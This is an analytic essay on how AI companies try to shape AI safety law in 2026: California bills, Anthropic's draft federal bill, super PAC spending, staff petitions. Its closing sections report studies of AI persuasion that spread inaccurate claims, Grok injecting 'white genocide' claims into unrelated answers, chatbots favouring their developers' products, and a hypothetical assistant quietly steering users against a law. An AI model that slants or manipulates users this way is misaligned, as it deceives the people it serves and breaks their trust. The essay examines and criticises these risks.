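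The endorsements came after the legislature had passed all four bills, on the same day that Newsom signed two of them. According to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026), SB 813 sets criteria for recognizing independent organizations that verify AI, and AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors. The Business Software Alliance opposed both because it feared a separate Californian system. On 30 September Newsom signed AB 1864, which covers companies that make synthetic DNA or the machines for producing it, according to the Governor of California's *California’s nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026). The fourth bill, SB 1119, set rules for chatbots used by children and appears to be the one Newsom signed on 10 September as Adam's Law.

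OpenAI's explanation is plausible, but the company had other reasons to act. The hack had embarrassed it, and states were passing laws whether or not it approved. In his post, Lehane calls the strategy "reverse federalism," in which states adopt similar laws and Congress later turns them into a national one. A company that expects several states to regulate it has good reason to help make their laws alike.

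Lehane also lists SB 53 among the laws OpenAI has supported, but Constantin describes it as a law the company once fought. OpenAI's 2025 letter asked for a way around California's rules, which is hard to call support. Nathan Calvin, who had campaigned for SB 53, said OpenAI subpoenaed him for private messages about the bill while it was pending. OpenAI said the subpoena was part of its lawsuit with Elon Musk.

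### Chris Lehane and the ballot measure

Lehane knows how to mobilize users. He worked in Bill Clinton's White House and on Al Gore's presidential campaign before running policy at Airbnb, where he promoted host clubs that lobbied city governments. He joined OpenAI in 2024 and is now its chief global affairs officer. Someone at OpenAI has therefore thought of asking its users for help, even if the company has decided against it.

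OpenAI came closest to Airbnb's methods with a California ballot measure. It and Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, had proposed competing measures on chatbots, which they merged in January 2026 as the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act. A campaign for it could have looked much like the one for Proposition 22, with a company asking its app's users to vote for a law it had helped write.

In March, child-safety and technology-policy groups sent OpenAI a letter urging it to withdraw the measure completely. EPIC (2026), a privacy group that signed the letter, argued that the measure's protections were too narrow and that it would limit families' ability to sue. At least seven families had already sued OpenAI over suicides and psychiatric hospitalizations of teenagers. The letter's broader objection was that "a company with this record does not get to write the rules."

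There is no sign that the measure reached voters in November, but it may still have put pressure on legislators. In California, sponsors can withdraw a measure before it qualifies for the ballot, so they can offer to drop it if legislators pass an acceptable law. The state passed its 2018 privacy law quickly partly because the sponsor of a stricter measure had made that offer. It is unclear whether OpenAI's measure had a similar effect, but the legislature did pass a law on the same subject.

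### How the companies shaped Adam's Law

Adam's Law is named after Adam Raine, a California teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after conversations with ChatGPT. Among other things, it requires chatbot companies to verify ages, offer crisis support and parental controls, and limit advertising aimed at children. Companies can be liable if they don't take reasonable measures against outputs such as encouragement of self-harm or romantic roleplay with children.

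OpenAI negotiated with the bill's three authors, and people familiar with the talks told Forlini the discussions sometimes got heated. An OpenAI spokesperson said Anthropic, Google, Meta and Amazon were "equally involved". Anthropic won an exemption from the law because it does not allow users under 18. A mass campaign could hardly have won such a specific exemption.

OpenAI did use a statistic about its users in its case for the bill. In a letter to Newsom on 28 August, OpenAI (2026) said that nearly nine in ten teenagers who use ChatGPT turn to it for learning, information, skills or productivity in a given week. It also praised the bill's authors for preserving features such as "responsible uses of memory", which lets a chatbot refer back to earlier conversations. The company was describing what its users wanted without having to find out whether they agreed.

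### Anthropic's federal bill

Anthropic has built much of its reputation on supporting regulation. It endorsed SB 53 before the legislature passed it, opposed SB 3444 and supported SB 315. In October 2026 Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been showing to lawmakers, and many of the company's usual allies were furious.

Under the draft, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of over $1 billion in damage or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) adds that the risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control. Independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and report any such risk within 72 hours of finishing an assessment. Developers could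 pay the evaluators as long as the payment didn't depend on the results. The draft would also override some state laws.

The thresholds are close to those in California's SB 53, but that law uses them to define the disasters a company must plan for, while Anthropic's draft would use them to limit when the government could intervene. The best argument against the draft is that officials might have strong evidence of danger without being able to show that a disaster was imminent.

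Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argues that Anthropic's draft is much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House proposal, and would arguably make it harder to stop a dangerous release than it is now. Hashim also fears that passing a weak law would use up Congress's interest in the subject. Gold (2026), in *Anthropic’s leaked AI bill sparks backlash*, describes the company as on the defensive.

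Anthropic replied that the bill reflected sensible proposals it had been making publicly since June. It also had a reason to want limits on the government's powers, because the Commerce Department had forced it to withdraw Fable in June without publishing any evidence. A rule that made officials prove their case might have prevented that order. But the rule would also apply to a model that really was dangerous, and Anthropic would benefit in both cases. The company has said it will revise the draft, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026).

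It was Anthropic's opponents who asked ordinary people to contact Congress about the draft. A petition on Civic Shout, a site for progressive campaigns, asked Congress to reject what it called a "50-death AI safety gamble". The petition's text does say that the threshold refers to predicted deaths, but someone who read only the title would miss this. Uber similarly exaggerated the cap on its cars.

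### Google, Meta and xAI

Google has argued for national rules rather than a patchwork of state ones. In March 2025 it asked the Trump administration to support overriding state laws on frontier models. That July it agreed to follow the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models, while warning that the AI Act could slow European development. In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google DeepMind of breaking an earlier voluntary safety commitment by releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro without promptly publishing full details of its safety tests.

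Meta refused to sign the European code. Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, said the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the AI Act. In the United States, Meta has put money into state elections, reportedly about $65 million by early 2026, to support candidates friendly to the industry. Opponents of leaving safety to companies like Meta often cite an internal Meta document that Reuters published in August 2025. The document had allowed the company's chatbots to have "sensual" conversations with children. Meta said those passages were errors and removed them.

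xAI signed only the safety and security chapter of the European code. Musk, its owner, had endorsed SB 1047 on X, his social network, but he did not ask his followers to call anyone. In December 2025 xAI sued California over a law that requires developers to disclose information about their training data. A lawsuit is another way to fight a rule without asking users for anything.

### Paying for influence

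Direct lobbying is still the companies' main tool. OpenAI, Meta, Alphabet and Microsoft together spent $50 million on federal lobbying in the first nine months of 2025, according to Tech Newsday. That figure covers all their lobbying, from taxes to antitrust, so it doesn't show how much they spent on AI safety.

Super PACs are American political committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future, the largest network of AI super PACs, launched in August 2025 with about $100 million. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, are also among its biggest donors. Its model was Fairshake, a cryptocurrency super PAC that spent heavily against the industry's critics in 2024.

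Public First, a rival network, wants stronger safeguards. Anthropic gave $40 million to the network's nonprofit arm, according to *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026), and Anthropic's chief executive gave $1 million to the network. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) notes that Anthropic barred the nonprofit from spending the company's donation on elections. The donation may still have helped Public First's candidates indirectly, by paying for other work.

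| Group | Main supporters | What it wants | Result in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Andreessen, Horowitz and the Brockmans | Light national rules that override state laws | Lost its three main competitive races |
| Public First | Anthropic and some of its staff | Binding safety rules | Its Democrats won; most of its Republicans lost |
| Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together | AI workers, teachers' unions and Democratic donors | Politicians who stand up to the AI industry | All 10 candidates they targeted lost |

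AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats, according to a tracker cited in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Gage uses a different tracker and gets $72.3 million. Groups that want more regulation spent $44.4 million of that and groups that want light regulation spent $27.9 million, although people often describe AI money as if it all opposed regulation. The $250 million figure in headlines also includes money from the cryptocurrency industry, which spent over $64 million on a single Senate race in Ohio and lost.

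### The race against Alex Bores

The most expensive fight was a Democratic primary in New York City in June. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, a state legislator who co-wrote the RAISE Act, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores finished second.

Leading the Future had wanted to show legislators that writing an AI safety law could end their careers. But the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety. One of the network's early advertisements attacked Bores over work that Palantir, his former employer, did for the immigration authorities. That choice of subject suggests the group may not have thought voters wanted weaker AI rules.

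The race also put OpenAI in an awkward position. The company says it supported the RAISE Act, but its president had helped pay for the campaign against one of the law's authors. Brockman gave the money personally, but a legislator deciding whether to trust OpenAI's support for a bill would probably notice the donation.

After June, the networks became cautious. They had spent $50.7 million in the primaries, but by late October only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested races in the general election. Sledge's sources suggest that the industry had realized how unpopular AI had become. In October, Sam Altman said that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

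### What voters did in November

Leading the Future's largest general-election effort was in South Carolina's Senate race. By Stan's count, groups linked to it spent $4.8 million supporting the Republican, Darline Graham. She lost to Annie Andrews, a Democrat who called her "Data Center Darline". The network also backed losing candidates in Montana and North Carolina. Most of its winners had safe seats, and it finished with just over $20 million unspent.

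The Democrats Public First backed included Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047 and SB 53 and won a House seat in San Francisco. Most of the Republicans it backed lost. White (2026), in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*, reports that Public First spent $600,000 against Gabe Evans, a Colorado Republican who lost his seat to the Democrat Manny Rutinel.

These results may overstate the influence of AI and of campaign spending on it. Democrats gained more than 40 House seats, so money spent against Republicans was likely to look effective. Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together mostly targeted Republicans, many of whom might have lost anyway. In an NBC exit poll cited by Gage, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote, but people can say this even if the issue didn't change their vote. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for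 AI policy*, judges that AI did not decide most votes outside some local races and ballot measures.

The local measures are better evidence because people voted on the industry directly. Voters opposed data centres in 40 of the 41 measures. Many were worried about electricity bills or noise rather than dangerous models, but an AI company would still have had difficulty rallying the public to its defence that year.

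The Alliance for a Better Future, a group associated with conservative politicians, tried a more direct message in Kansas. It bought an advertisement that promoted AI and warned that left-wing politicians would regulate it "for their benefit". The Republican senator the group supported lost, but the group spent only $81,000, too little for the result to prove much about the message.

White observes that much of Fairshake's influence in Congress depends on lawmakers fearing it. Culpepper and Thelen's platform power also depends on fear, but of voters rather than donors, and it costs the company nothing. The AI industry's super PACs tried to buy similar power. After November, lawmakers have less reason to fear them, and groups on the other side now threaten politicians too. In October, Guardrails Action warned candidates that they would face "active, mobilized opposition" if they did not commit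 to safety rules, according to *Progressive groups lay out AI demands for candidates* (Gold, 2026).

### Developers' own staff

Employees of frontier developers have also organized, but they asked for more government involvement. *AI company employees petition US government for regulation* (Washenko, 2026) reports that staff of Anthropic and its rivals signed *Pacing the Frontier*, the letter of 28 July 2026 on deliberately slowing automated AI research.

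Company leaders signed too, so this was not a revolt against management, or at least not only that. Willison names Dario Amodei and Jack Clark of Anthropic among the signatories, along with OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Ilya Sutskever, who runs Safe Superintelligence. Some employees may feel pressure to sign when their chief executive does. But the staff knew the technology well, and many had shares that could lose value if the government slowed its development.

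Six weeks later, OpenAI said governments should agree on when development should slow or stop. Lehane's post did not mention the letter, but it cited an essay by Pachocki that called for "extreme caution". The staff may have influenced the company, or both may have been responding to the same advances.

A legislator might reasonably give these signatures more weight than a similar number of emails from ChatGPT users. The signatories were asking for something that could cost them money, and they had seen models that the public had not.

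### An assistant that raises the subject

OpenAI and its rivals have a tool that Uber lacked. People talk with their AI assistants about almost anything, and a company could instruct its assistant to bring up a bill, answer objections and offer to draft a letter to the right legislator.

Two large studies from 2025 suggest conversations with language models could change people's opinions. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence*, Hackenburg and colleagues had nearly 77,000 people in Britain discuss political issues with 19 language models. Participants rated their agreement with a position on a 100-point scale. The most persuasive setup moved them by an average of 15.9 points, and by 26.1 points if they had disagreed at the start. Conversations were 41% to 52% more persuasive than a written message of about 200 words. Between 36% and 42% of the effect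 remained a month later.

The researchers also looked at what made a model persuasive. Additional training raised its persuasiveness by as much as 51%, and instructions on how to argue raised it by up to 27%. Tailoring arguments to the individual added less than a percentage point. Models were most persuasive when they made many factual claims, but the methods that made them more persuasive also made those claims less accurate. In the most persuasive setup, about 30% of the claims were inaccurate. A developer using these methods to fight a safety law would give its critics many false statements to cite.

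*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, by Lin and colleagues, tested conversations about real elections. Before the 2024 American election, a model arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, and one arguing for Trump moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards him. The effects were about 10 points in Canada and Poland. The researchers also found large effects on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalize psychedelics. That measure is probably the better comparison for an AI safety law, because few people have firm views about either.

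Unlike the participants in these studies, people who open ChatGPT to fix a spreadsheet haven't agreed to discuss politics, and many would be annoyed if it brought up SB 53. Getting someone to phone a legislator is also harder than changing their opinion. But the Michigan experiment on anti-bullying legislation found that about 22 calls could influence a state legislator's vote. An assistant with millions of users would need to persuade only a tiny share of them to produce that many calls in every district.

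### What would stop a company

In May 2025 xAI's chatbot, Grok, began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in answers to unrelated questions. xAI blamed an unauthorized change to the chatbot's instructions and began publishing those instructions. The incident showed how easily a company can make an assistant raise a political subject. Users noticed within hours, but Grok was answering in public on X, where anyone could compare its replies. A subtler slant in private conversations would be harder to detect.

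There is little research on whether assistants take their makers' side when people ask about AI regulation. *DarkBench*, a 2025 test of manipulative behaviour in chatbots, asked them to compare products and found that some favoured their own developer's. This doesn't show that they would also favour their developer's position on a law, but outsiders could use the same method to find out. They could ask each company's assistant about a bill that affects that company and a bill that affects only a rival, and compare the answers.

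The companies have published rules that would forbid such a campaign, some more clearly than others. OpenAI prohibits customers from using its models for political campaigning or lobbying, but this rule does not clearly bind OpenAI itself. Semafor's *OpenAI shut down DC company's pitch to apply ChatGPT to politics* describes an early case in which OpenAI enforced its limits, and points out that the company can also build safeguards into the chatbot. OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, comes closer to forbidding such a campaign because it bars the models from steering users towards an agenda of their own. The constitution that Anthropic published for Claude in January 2026 is more specific, and states that Claude should be as candid about Anthropic's conduct and policy positions as about anyone else's.

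These rules are promises rather than legal limits, because a company can rewrite them. The backlash from breaking them may be a stronger deterrent. Lawmakers treated the calls TikTok prompted as proof that it could manipulate its audience, even though it had used a pop-up that everyone could see. If a developer's assistant quietly argued against a safety law, legislators would have a new reason to pass one.
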